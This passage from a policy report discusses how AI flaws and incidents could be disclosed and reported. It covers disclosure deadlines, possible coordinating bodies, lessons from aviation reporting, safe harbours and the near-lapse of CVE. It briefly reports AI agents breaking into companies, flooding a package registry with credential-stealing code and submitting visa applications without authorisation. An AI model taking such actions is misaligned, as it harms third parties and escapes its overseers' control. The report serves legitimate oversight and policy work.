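| Serious vulnerability, one developer | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Less serious vulnerability, one developer | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Vulnerability affecting several developers | Day 45, on the same day for all | Day 45 |
| Vulnerability with no complete fix | By day 45, with the rate at which attacks still succeed | Withheld while this protects users, with a review every 90 days |

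If a flaw fits several rows, active exploitation should take priority, followed by the lack of a complete fix. The clock would start when the body first sends the report to a developer, which it should do within three business days of receiving it. CISA and its partners suggest the same time for acknowledging a report. TechInformed notes that they also want reports kept out of ordinary customer-support queues. If the body later discovers that another developer has the same flaw, that developer would join the existing schedule and could ask for more time. A new version of the model would not restart the clock unless tests showed that the flaw was gone.

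For incidents, the developer should warn those affected within 24 hours of identifying them, and notify the body within 72 hours of learning of the event, or within 24 hours if people are still in danger. The developer could then follow the Code of Practice, sending updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The public should get a short account within 30 days of the first notice. This rule would have given Services Australia time to repair its portal, but it would not have let Google wait seven or eight weeks to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies.

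A developer that wanted an extension would have to apply before the deadline, show what it had done so far, propose a new date and protect users in the meantime. The body's staff could grant one extension of up to 14 days. A panel would have to approve anything longer, and could do so only for obstacles outside the developer's control, such as a change to a shared technical standard or a repair to equipment in hospitals. An unfinished investigation would not be enough, because the developer can publish what it knows and correct it later.

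When one developer out of ten is late, the panel should ask how many people use its product and whether the other nine have finished. If the other nine have finished, a short wait does their users little harm. The body should publish the developer's name and the length of every extension, but not the nature of the flaw. The extension should end at once if attackers start using the flaw or someone else publishes it.

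## Who could run it?

Several organisations already do part of this work, from a university coordination centre to a White House task force. A body that ran the whole schedule would need:

- technical skill, such as the ability to reproduce a flaw in a model or follow an agent through hundreds of steps
- independence from developers, who should not choose its leaders or control its income
- power to obtain evidence from a company that would rather keep it
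- the ability to keep secrets, including working attacks on products that millions of people use
- secure funding, so that no single budget decision can close it
- reach across borders, because the finder, the developer and the victim may be in three different countries
- the trust of finders, who want reports to lead to repairs, and of companies, who fear that the body will misuse them

Some of these requirements conflict. A body that can fine companies will get evidence more easily but find it harder to win their trust. One that publishes everything it receives may be popular with finders, but it can't withhold the details of an attack for 45 days.

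The ratings in the table are judgements about each candidate as it stood in early December 2026.

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Power to get evidence | Secrecy | Funding | Reach | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC and its AI team | Strong on security | Strong | None | Strong | Fair | Fair | Strong |
| CISA | Strong on security | Strong | Weak | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair |
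| NIST's AI centre with the NSA | Strong | Fair | Weak | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak with foreign finders |
| White House task force | Borrowed from agencies | Fair | Unclear | Fair | Weak | Weak | Untested |
| EU AI Office | Fair | Strong | Strong | Untested | Strong | Fair | Weak with companies |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Weak | Strong | Weak | Fair | Fair | Weak | Untested |
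| Industry body | Strong | Weak | Depends on its members | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak with finders |
| AI Incident Database | Fair | Strong | None | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong with finders |
| OECD | Fair | Strong | None | Untested | Fair | Strong | Fair |

### The American agencies

CERT/CC comes closest to doing the job already. Its parent institute has an AI Security Incident Response Team, whose specialists help CERT/CC review reports from FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can look for the same weakness in other companies' products, issue CVE identifiers and publish notes to warn users. Finders and companies have worked with CERT/CC for decades, which helps when it asks them to keep a secret. But it can't make a developer hand over logs or even reply. Its experience is mostly in security, so it would need to hire or borrow a pharmacist to judge Tomas's report.

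CISA has its own reporting platform and a firmer place in government. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to subpoena critical infrastructure companies about cyberattacks, but didn't design that power for an AI developer whose agent has attacked somebody else.

NIST's centre for advanced AI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software company Emergent, describes voluntary pre-release testing of models by CAISSI and the NSA. Few other outsiders have worked with unreleased models.

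In October, the two agencies and CISA published guidance that created channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to all three, as Hoefer explains. Companies may still be unsure what to report. In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", but the guidance also counts incidents that affect nobody outside the developer. A company whose agents had taken over an internal server could read the announcement and conclude it had nothing to report.

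The NSA's intelligence work is a bigger obstacle. The agency gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so a researcher in Brazil might reasonably fear that it would use an unfixed flaw instead of helping to fix it. CAISSI could receive reports by itself and ask the NSA for help only when necessary.

NIST is still working out who should be responsible for what. In May 2026, it held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. Its account of the workshop, published in November, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST lists information sharing and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. It also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The plans are sensible, but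 they suggest that the US government was still some way from having a working system.

### The White House task force

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is designing another reporting channel. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, is responsible for the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Its scope is much broader than that of the channel for control incidents.

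The task force's legal power is unclear. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that its model had submitted visa applications. The next day, the task force said that disclosing and fixing such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", though Stan reports that their first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

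About a month later, according to Emergent, the task force took a softer approach, urging federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to report critical incidents. This may be a better policy, but a company could hardly rely on it yet, because each agency would have to adopt the limits itself and the 12 months would run well past the task force's own 120 days.

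Congress could provide a firmer basis. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on June 25, that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) discusses what may be the same bill, which would cover behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill had evidently not become law by November 30, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

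Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a different approach that senators have been considering, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. CAISSI is in the secretary's department and could do the technical work. This power could give CAISSI access to evidence that it now gets only with a company's consent, but it wouldn't require developers to report incidents.

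### What the EU's AI Office did with OpenAI's notice

The AI Office has more legal power than any American candidate. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from the developers of the most powerful models, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales, which would be $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

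OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later gave it documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information in October, according to press reports summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

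As of December 6, the AI Office was looking into the incidents but had not opened a formal investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote in November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. But on December 6, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

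This is still more than any American agency is known to have done with a developer's notice. The AI Office chooses its own questions, and the AI Act allows fines for misleading answers, whereas OpenAI could set the terms on which METR saw its records. The main legal risk for the AI Office is the Act's exemption for research. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might argue that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research, though some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research.

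The EU's system is weaker at warning other developers. GovAI points out that it does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons across the industry. A company trying to avoid OpenAI's mistakes would have learned much more from METR than from the AI Office.

### California's emergency office

California's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, takes reports of critical safety incidents from AI developers and the public under SB 53. From 2027, it must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes companies' names.

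OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the office is well placed to deal with them. But it has no particular expertise in AI, and the legal threshold is so high that few events are likely to reach it. If the office receives only one report every few years, it can't become good at judging them. It would make more sense for the state to forward its reports to a specialist body than to build a second one.

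### Industry, nonprofit and international bodies

An industry body would have the opposite problem, with plenty of expertise but little independence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Finance has organisations of this kind. FINRA, which American stockbrokers pay for, can demand their records and expel firms that break its rules. Expulsion is a serious threat because a firm generally can't deal with the public unless it belongs to FINRA. An AI developer, by contrast, could leave a voluntary body that asked for its logs.

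Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective but needs the involvement of the government and others to ensure safety and public trust. Disclosure deadlines need this outside involvement because, when a flaw affects every member of an industry body, all of them may prefer a long embargo, and nobody in the body represents the finder or the users. An industry body could safely set technical standards and pass warnings between companies, but somebody else should set the deadlines.

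The AI Incident Database does not have this conflict of interest, and anyone can use it. But it exists to publish cases, so it's a poor place to keep reports of unfixed flaws, and it cannot obtain evidence that companies withhold. It would be more useful as the public archive for a body that can obtain that evidence.

The OECD could help countries use the same definitions and exchange reports, but it can't order a company to do anything, and China is not a member. Many governments also lack an office that could receive its warnings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Qiao and colleagues led the work for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation,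 and they call for coordinated incident reporting across borders. This suggests some interest in China in a shared system, although they did not write on behalf of any government.

### The Disclosure Coordination Center

None of these bodies does everything that Tomas needs. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper summarised by Longpre and Appel, proposes a new body to handle flaws. Its 34 authors include people from Google, Microsoft, universities and bug bounty companies, so the idea has at least some support both inside and outside the big AI companies, though they could not commit their employers to it.

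Tomas would begin with a standard AI Flaw Report. He would name the chatbot, say when he used it, explain how to reproduce the dangerous answers and list the policies they violate. Because the flaw concerns what the chatbot writes, he would also state how often the dangerous answers appeared, which was 12 times in 200.

The report would carry tags to help recipients decide what to fix first. Tomas's tags might be "medical advice", "no attacker needed" and "may affect other chatbots". Staff would need to check whether the flaw might affect other chatbots, since Tomas has tested only one.

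The Center would then send the report to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build AI models into products without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a warning. Subscriptions would help, because the Center wouldn't have to find the subscribers itself. The maker of a pharmacy app could sign up for all reports about the model it uses, and a hospital could sign up for everything tagged "medical advice".

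Wider circulation makes leaks more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report, sending it to the ten affected developers carries about a 10% risk of a leak, while sending it to 50 subscribers carries about a 40% risk. One of the subscribers might also be an attacker. The Center could reduce the danger by sending subscribers only a warning and precautions, and sending working prompts only to developers that need them to fix the flaw.

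The Center would also set publication dates for sensitive flaws, and could start with the default dates in the schedule above.

CERT/CC would be a natural host, since it already does similar work for software. It would have to add specialists in harms that don't involve an attacker, and ideally several governments would share the cost. Because the Center would not compel anyone, it could begin without a new law, but it would be better suited to flaws that outsiders can demonstrate than to incidents whose evidence is inside a company.

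### One centre or a federation?

Following CVE's model, a small governing body could license many organisations to handle reports under common rules, instead of relying on one centre. CERT/CC might handle reports of attacks, a medicines regulator those of dangerous health advice, and a child protection organisation those of abuse material, which it may already have legal permission to hold. National bodies could deal with finders in their own languages.

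The main attraction is expertise, since no single office is likely to employ good pharmacists, biologists and specialists in escaped agents. One centre might manage the ten largest developers, but there are far too many suppliers for it to know them all. Matias and Zhang note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, about half of them for agents meant to operate in unconstrained environments.

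But a federation could easily miss patterns. In the earlier example, complaints about ten chatbots doubled in one month, and a hub that received all of them could be almost certain that something had changed. If five licensed organisations each covered two of the chatbots instead, each would see eight complaints rather than the usual four. That happens by chance about one month in 20, so none of them would have much reason for alarm.

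The organisations could solve this by sending their monthly counts to a shared register. The counts would not contain attack methods, so the register could be open to all the organisations.

The organisations would also need to agree on what counts as a flaw. Otherwise, a finder could take a report rejected by one organisation to another, and a developer might encourage finders to use the most lenient one. The governing body could prevent this by giving each report a single identifier, assigning it to one lead organisation and hearing appeals.

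An AI developer could receive and check reports about its own model, but an outside organisation should decide whether to reject them. AI disclosure should differ in this respect from CVE, which lets vendors judge reports about their own products.

A federation with a strong centre therefore seems better than either extreme. The centre would keep the register, set deadlines and settle disputes, while specialists would judge the reports. Starting with two or three specialist organisations would be sensible, because common rules are much easier to change before hundreds have adopted them.

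### Should the same body learn and punish?

Flaw reports mostly come from outsiders, but incident reports often come from the company at fault. Hoefer points out that a candid report may reveal exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Other developers need these details to avoid the same failure, but a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer could use them to win a case against the company.

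The main argument for having separate bodies to learn from incidents and to penalize companies is that engineers will ask lawyers to write their reports if they expect the reader to impose a fine. Aviation separates the two tasks for this reason. A body that only studies incidents can also tell a company's competitors what went wrong without seeming to announce a verdict.

However, a learning body with no connection to an enforcer may receive no reports from a company that prefers to stay silent. Separation can also hide repeated misconduct. If a developer reported the same preventable failure five times in confidence, the regulator might treat the sixth failure as a first offence. Victims also have an interest in the facts, regardless of which arrangement suits the engineers.

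Existing systems differ in whether the body that receives reports also enforces the rules. In the EU, the AI Office does both. California separates the roles, since the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The roles overlap in the White House task force because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Merken and Scarcella say the commission could take action against a company that conceals known dangers in its AI systems. A developer that reports frankly to the task force is therefore giving information to someone whose agency could take it to court.

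The reported EU investigations could also discourage candour. Their targets, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published far more about their own incidents than Google has. Google is not a reported target, even though Gemini broke into three companies. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to say little. There are innocent explanations for the choice of targets, such as the seriousness of the incidents, and the Commission also sent its first questions to other leading developers. But the AI Office would have to work hard to persuade companies that candour had not made things worse for OpenAI and Anthropic.

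Separating the bodies need not give companies immunity for what their agents do. The law could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence while letting them collect the same facts from logs and witnesses. The learning body would tell the regulator whether a company had reported on time, so that the regulator could penalise those that had not, and would pass on evidence of lies or destroyed records. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which seems wise because a promise of protection is hard to withdraw once companies depend on it.

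### Who should investigate?

GovAI also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The developer knows its systems best and must begin the investigation, if only to stop the harm, but it should not make the final judgment on whether its managers ignored a warning.

A regulator could demand the evidence, but it might focus on whether the company broke a rule. CAISSI has better technical skills, but if it had tested a model before release and missed the problem, it would be investigating its own work. METR also has the skills, though it has no power to insist on access.

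The learning body could use legal powers to obtain evidence and hire specialists, such as METR, to analyse it. It would choose the questions, pay the specialists and decide what to remove before publication. All large developers could fund the system through a fixed levy, so that no specialist relied on the company under investigation for payment.

The body would need only a small staff at first. Three outside researchers studied the Hugging Face break-in for about a month. If each case took three people a full month, ten cases a year would take 30 months of work, or between two and three full-time investigators. Investigations that also covered earlier alerts and management decisions might take three times as long, so the same ten cases would require seven or eight investigators.

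Someone would then have to check whether the company had followed the advice. GovAI wants developers to plan a fix for each failure and authorities to confirm that the developers have carried it out. This task suits the regulator, which can order a company to finish a repair. The investigators should publish their recommendations first, so that other developers don't have to wait for the company and the regulator to agree.

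## Would a duty to report make people less candid?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes to a colleague, "We saw the same alert in May and let the test run." Other developers could learn a lot from that admission, but a lawyer suing the company over what its agents did next could use it against the company. Hoefer raises this problem for candid reports in general, and a legal duty to report could make it worse.

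A company that reports by choice can decide that frankness is worth the risk. If the law requires the report, a mistake or omission may be an offence, so lawyers will check every line. An engineer's frank sentence might become "staff identified unusual activity and took appropriate steps", which would fit California's "short and plain statement" but teach readers nothing. The checking takes time, so the report arrives on the last permitted day. Managers may also tell engineers to phone each other instead of writing things down. They may even stop searching old logs to avoid finding something they would have to report. A company that used to volunteer near misses may start to report only what the law requires.

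OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in is an example of the candour that a duty to report could discourage. The company disclosed alerts that staff had missed or dismissed, although no American law clearly required it to, and journalists promptly used them to criticise it.

But much of this risk comes from liability, not from the duty to report. A plaintiff could demand the engineer's message in court even if the law had never required a report, so companies already have a reason to be guarded. No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public about the German wiki, yet people familiar with the matter told Reuters that legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied this. Candour may depend less on whether a report is compulsory than on what others can do with it, an issue with which aviation has about 50 years of experience.

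### How American pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

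The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided it would learn more about near misses if somebody else received the reports. It asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in 1976.

Under the procedure in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot fills in a form with a strip for their name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. Its staff then delete anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA doesn't let its ASRS analysts have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

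The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot, but it may hear about the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and doesn't reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years, and must have sent the report within ten days of when they knew, or should have known, of the violation.

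| What the pilot reports | Does NASA pass on the pilot's name? | Can the FAA impose a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake that nobody else noticed | No | No |
| An honest mistake that a controller also noticed | No | Not if the pilot meets the conditions |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | Yes, if it has evidence from elsewhere |
| An accident | Yes, to the FAA and accident investigators | Yes |
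| A crime | Yes, to the FAA and the Department of Justice | Yes |

The resulting reports can be very frank. One in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) came from a private pilot who strayed half a mile into controlled airspace at Monterey, California, for about a minute. The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace and choosing to fly under part of it instead of over it, admissions that a lawyer might have removed. The pilot also said that radio contact with controllers had been poor along that coast for years.

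ASRS received 11,992 reports in June 2026, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It has received more than 2.3 million in total and issued about 8,150 safety alerts. NASA doesn't verify the reports. They show that many people will admit mistakes under these conditions, but we can't tell whether people admit most of their mistakes, because nobody can count the ones they keep to themselves.

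### Compulsory reports with protection in Europe

ASRS is voluntary, so it can't show whether people remain candid when they have to report. European aviation provides a better test. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, engineers, controllers and others must report listed events, such as near collisions and structural defects, within 72 hours. They usually report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. Employers and governments must also run voluntary systems for hazards that aren't on the compulsory list.

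The same protection covers both kinds of report. National databases can't contain names, and employers can't punish staff for what they reported. Governments generally can't bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because somebody reported it. People lose this protection if they broke the rules wilfully, or if they seriously disregarded an obvious risk and so caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. National criminal law takes priority, and injured people can still sue if their country's law allows it.

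Reporting increased after the rules took effect. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) counted just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%, which is more than would be expected from the growth in air traffic. Switzerland's aviation office, FOCA, handled 14,972 reports in 2025 and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture.

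These figures are evidence against the claim that a duty to report must lead people to conceal incidents. They don't show that the duty caused the increase, because an earlier EU law already required compulsory reporting systems, and the new one strengthened both the duty and the protection. The total is also weak evidence of how candid the reports were, although government authorities told the Commission that quality had improved too.

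Industry representatives were less satisfied. They said some events still went unreported, and 23 of 25 at one workshop said it was unclear what happened to reports after the authorities received them. A body for AI incidents should tell people what it did with the information they reported, because they have little reason to write a careful report if they think nobody will use it.

### Companies have a worse record

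Both aviation systems mainly protect individuals, while AI reporting laws mostly apply to companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that when it was unclear which documents about safety defects American carmakers had to give the road safety regulator, they denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One company later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

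Companies also found a way around some American laws on data breaches. Several states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. According to a 2023 study by Kesari, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Kesari also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Even a duty that companies partly evade can therefore reduce harm, possibly because it makes them more careful.

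The AI Act has a similar problem with unclear terms. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes the RubyGems incident, in which OpenAI's agents flooded a registry of software packages with hundreds of their own, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the EU's AI Office, and LawAI, a legal research group, thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain why. If so, a clearer definition might encourage candour more than a promise of leniency would.

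A regulator can depend heavily on compulsory reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the main US medical device database because the law requires them to. However, this figure doesn't measure how many problems go unreported. If 1,000 devices failed, manufacturers might report 900 failures and doctors and patients the other 100, or manufacturers might report 90 and doctors and patients 10. Manufacturers would supply 90% of the reports in both cases, but in the second case the regulator would miss 900 failures.

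Removing the duty wouldn't guarantee better reports. The US railway regulator copied ASRS, including having NASA run the system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and an independent host evidently didn't persuade most companies to take part.

### Why AI incidents are harder to anonymise

NASA can keep an airline pilot anonymous because there are thousands of them, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier AI labs at roughly five. Even if a report about 700 agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models left out OpenAI's name, every competitor would still know whose agents they were.

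The body could remove more details from reports, but other developers often need those details. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that a full description of an agent may include its permissions, memory, messages, tools and code. Such a report could expose trade secrets and users' personal data, and the reporting system could become a target for attackers. A developer may be unable to explain an agent's behaviour without describing how it trained the agent, whereas a pilot can describe a confusing approach to an airport without revealing how the airline makes money.

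Employees are also easier to identify. If only six people knew that an alert had gone unanswered, removing the reporter's name would do little to protect them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* notes that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, whereas the AI industry has almost no unions. An AI engineer may be more afraid of losing their job than of facing a regulator.

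The FAA's arrangements for companies are a closer model for AI developers than ASRS is. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers companies with approval to design or build aircraft that voluntarily report their own apparent violations. The regulator knows which company is reporting, so any protection has to come from limits on how it uses the information, and AI developers would need this kind of protection too.

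ASRS's treatment of accidents would also work well for AI. It encourages people to report near misses but does not promise confidentiality for accidents. AI rules could offer generous protection for near misses and much less for events that harmed someone. The generous protection would still cover most events if AI incidents resemble medical ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

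The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also argues for separating information sharing from incident reporting, because they serve different purposes. Its members have an interest in keeping voluntary exchanges away from regulators. Even so, the aviation record supports this separation for near misses, though it doesn't justify letting a company avoid a compulsory report by calling a harmful incident "information sharing".

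### Safe harbour for companies that report early

GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours that would reward candid, early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. Depending on how lawmakers wrote the rule, it could protect either the report or the company's conduct.

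Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records and its developer reports this the next day. Under a narrow safe harbour, the hospital couldn't use the report as evidence, but it could still sue using its own records and demand the agent's logs. Under a broad one, the developer would owe the hospital nothing, so the hospital would have to pay for the damage itself.

The narrow version keeps the developer mostly accountable, though the hospital might struggle to find the right logs without the report. The broad version would give the developer more reason to be frank but less reason to prevent the next accident. The Institute for Security and Technology describes liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop of a proposed system for governing frontier AI, and that role for liability is a good reason to reject broad immunity.

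The EU's Code of Practice already offers very limited protection, in that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further by treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and by monitoring them instead of imposing penalties. This would be easy to introduce, but a regulator might become too lenient with a company that repeatedly reported the same failure.

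ASRS limits this risk by refusing to waive penalties for someone with a violation in the previous five years. A developer running a billion agent tasks would probably lose its protection almost at once under that rule. A more practical rule would waive the penalty the first time a particular safeguard failed, but not if it failed again because the company hadn't repaired it.

### Reporting without penalty, and reporting in confidence

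India's AI governance guidelines favour reporting without penalty. This removes an obvious reason to hide an incident, and it would suit a new system whose users are still learning what to report. It also weakens the regulator's power over a company that reports frankly but fixes nothing. The protection should therefore cover the act of reporting, while the regulator keeps the power to order repairs and penalise a company that ignores the order.

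Another option is to keep the first report confidential and publish an account later. Engineers could then write down what they suspect without worrying that an early guess will make the news. The drawback is that the public has to wait, though the people affected should still get a warning immediately.

Publishing the reports later would restore some accountability, but a company that expects its first report to be published word for word will write it cautiously. The body could instead publish its own account and keep the engineers' early guesses private. It would have to add anything important that the company had left out, so the body would need access to the underlying records.

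### Penalties for silence

A company might still stay silent if it thinks nobody will find out. The law can deter this by making the penalty for hiding an incident much larger than the penalty for the incident itself, especially where discovery is unlikely. If a partial safe harbour halved what a company loses by reporting promptly, it would also halve the penalty needed to deter hiding.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is unlikely to be enough on its own to make companies report candidly, because a frank report could easily expose a company to a lawsuit that costs more.

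Large penalties can also make companies report every trivial event to be safe, and they give companies a reason not to look for incidents. For California, LawAI recommends a duty to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so that a company can't avoid its obligations by remaining ignorant. ASRS's ten-day limit addresses the same problem for pilots, because it can start when a pilot should have known about a violation.

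A regulator would have to decide what counts as reasonable detection. It should penalise companies for failing to search for incidents, not for finding more than their competitors, because otherwise the companies with the best monitoring would look the most dangerous.

### Whistleblower channels

Employees can reveal incidents that their company has decided to hide. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that both California and the EU have whistleblower protections covering frontier AI developers. The governments that signed the Paris Call also promised confidential channels.

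Whistleblowers make penalties for silence more effective. If the possibility of an employee speaking up raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter silence would fall by 80%.

This makes people inside the company somewhat less candid. Managers who fear leaks may tell fewer people about an incident, which would make it harder to investigate. A whistleblower may also misunderstand an event or reveal a flaw before it has a fix. Sending reports to a competent body instead of straight to the press reduces these risks, but only if the body responds.

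The body should accept anonymous reports, since even a strong law against retaliation often helps an employee only after the employer has retaliated. It should also let those who report answer follow-up questions without giving their names, because a short anonymous tip may be impossible to check. An AI reporting system could also include a safeguard from European aviation, where each country must name a body to which employees can complain if an employer punishes them for reporting.

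### Protecting outside researchers

A safe harbour for researchers gives up less accountability than one for companies. Tomas did not build the chatbot that approved a dangerous combination of medicines, so protecting him doesn't excuse whoever did. He may still face legal risks that the developer doesn't.

If Tomas used a script to send the chatbot his 200 questions, he may have broken terms of service that forbid automated data collection. Terms may also forbid reverse engineering, or working out how a product operates by studying its behaviour. A researcher who probes a system's security might also face a claim of unauthorised access under computer misuse law. Bugcrowd, which has a commercial interest in the subject, says unclear laws have led to legal threats and even jail for well-meaning hackers. It also says some people who find AI flaws now keep quiet, or disclose them informally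 without telling the company.

In the Bugcrowd article, one of Longpre's co-authors on *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls on developers to define what researchers may test and to exempt those who stay within these rules from liability. That co-author also helped found Disclose.io, a project that already offers standard legal wording for ordinary software.

For AI, the wording would need to authorise good-faith testing for safety flaws even where the general terms forbid automated queries. It should also set limits, such as using no more personal data than necessary and stopping once the flaw is clear. Tomas would need some leeway on when to stop, because he can't measure an error rate with a single question. The developer should also promise not to ban him for this testing, since a ban could stop his research even without a lawsuit.

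The big developers' bounty programmes mostly cover only security vulnerabilities, and a promise with the same limit might not help Tomas. Even a well-written promise would bind only the company that made it. To check whether ten chatbots give the same dangerous answer, Tomas would need permission from ten developers, and the developer with the most to hide could refuse.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators alongside whistleblower protections. A law could give researchers the same protection at every developer and limit criminal liability, which a company can't do by itself. Attackers might claim to be researchers, so the law should protect people only if they avoided unnecessary damage and promptly reported what they found. It should not require them to keep quiet indefinitely.

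## What can go wrong when one body runs the system?

Even researchers with full legal protection need a working system to report to. In April 2025, CVE, the main one for software, almost stopped. MITRE, which operates CVE for the US government, warned that its contract was about to expire. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the CVE website would stay up but would list no new vulnerabilities after April 16. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice-president, expected this to harm national databases, security products, incident response and critical infrastructure.

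CISA extended the contract within hours. The Record (2025) reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension would last 11 months, until March 16, 2026. CISA denied that money had been the problem. Hartman blamed "a contract administration issue" in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*. But Barsoum said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", so money was probably part of the problem.

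CVE was already a federation by then, with 453 organisations able to assign identifiers, but it was still vulnerable because new records depended on a service that one contractor ran and one government funded. A federated body for AI would be just as fragile if its shared register had a single sponsor.

Still, the scare lasted about a day, and CVE never stopped. An AI company could close its own reporting channel at any time, and no one outside the company would have a contract they could extend to keep it open.

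### Who pays, and who decides?

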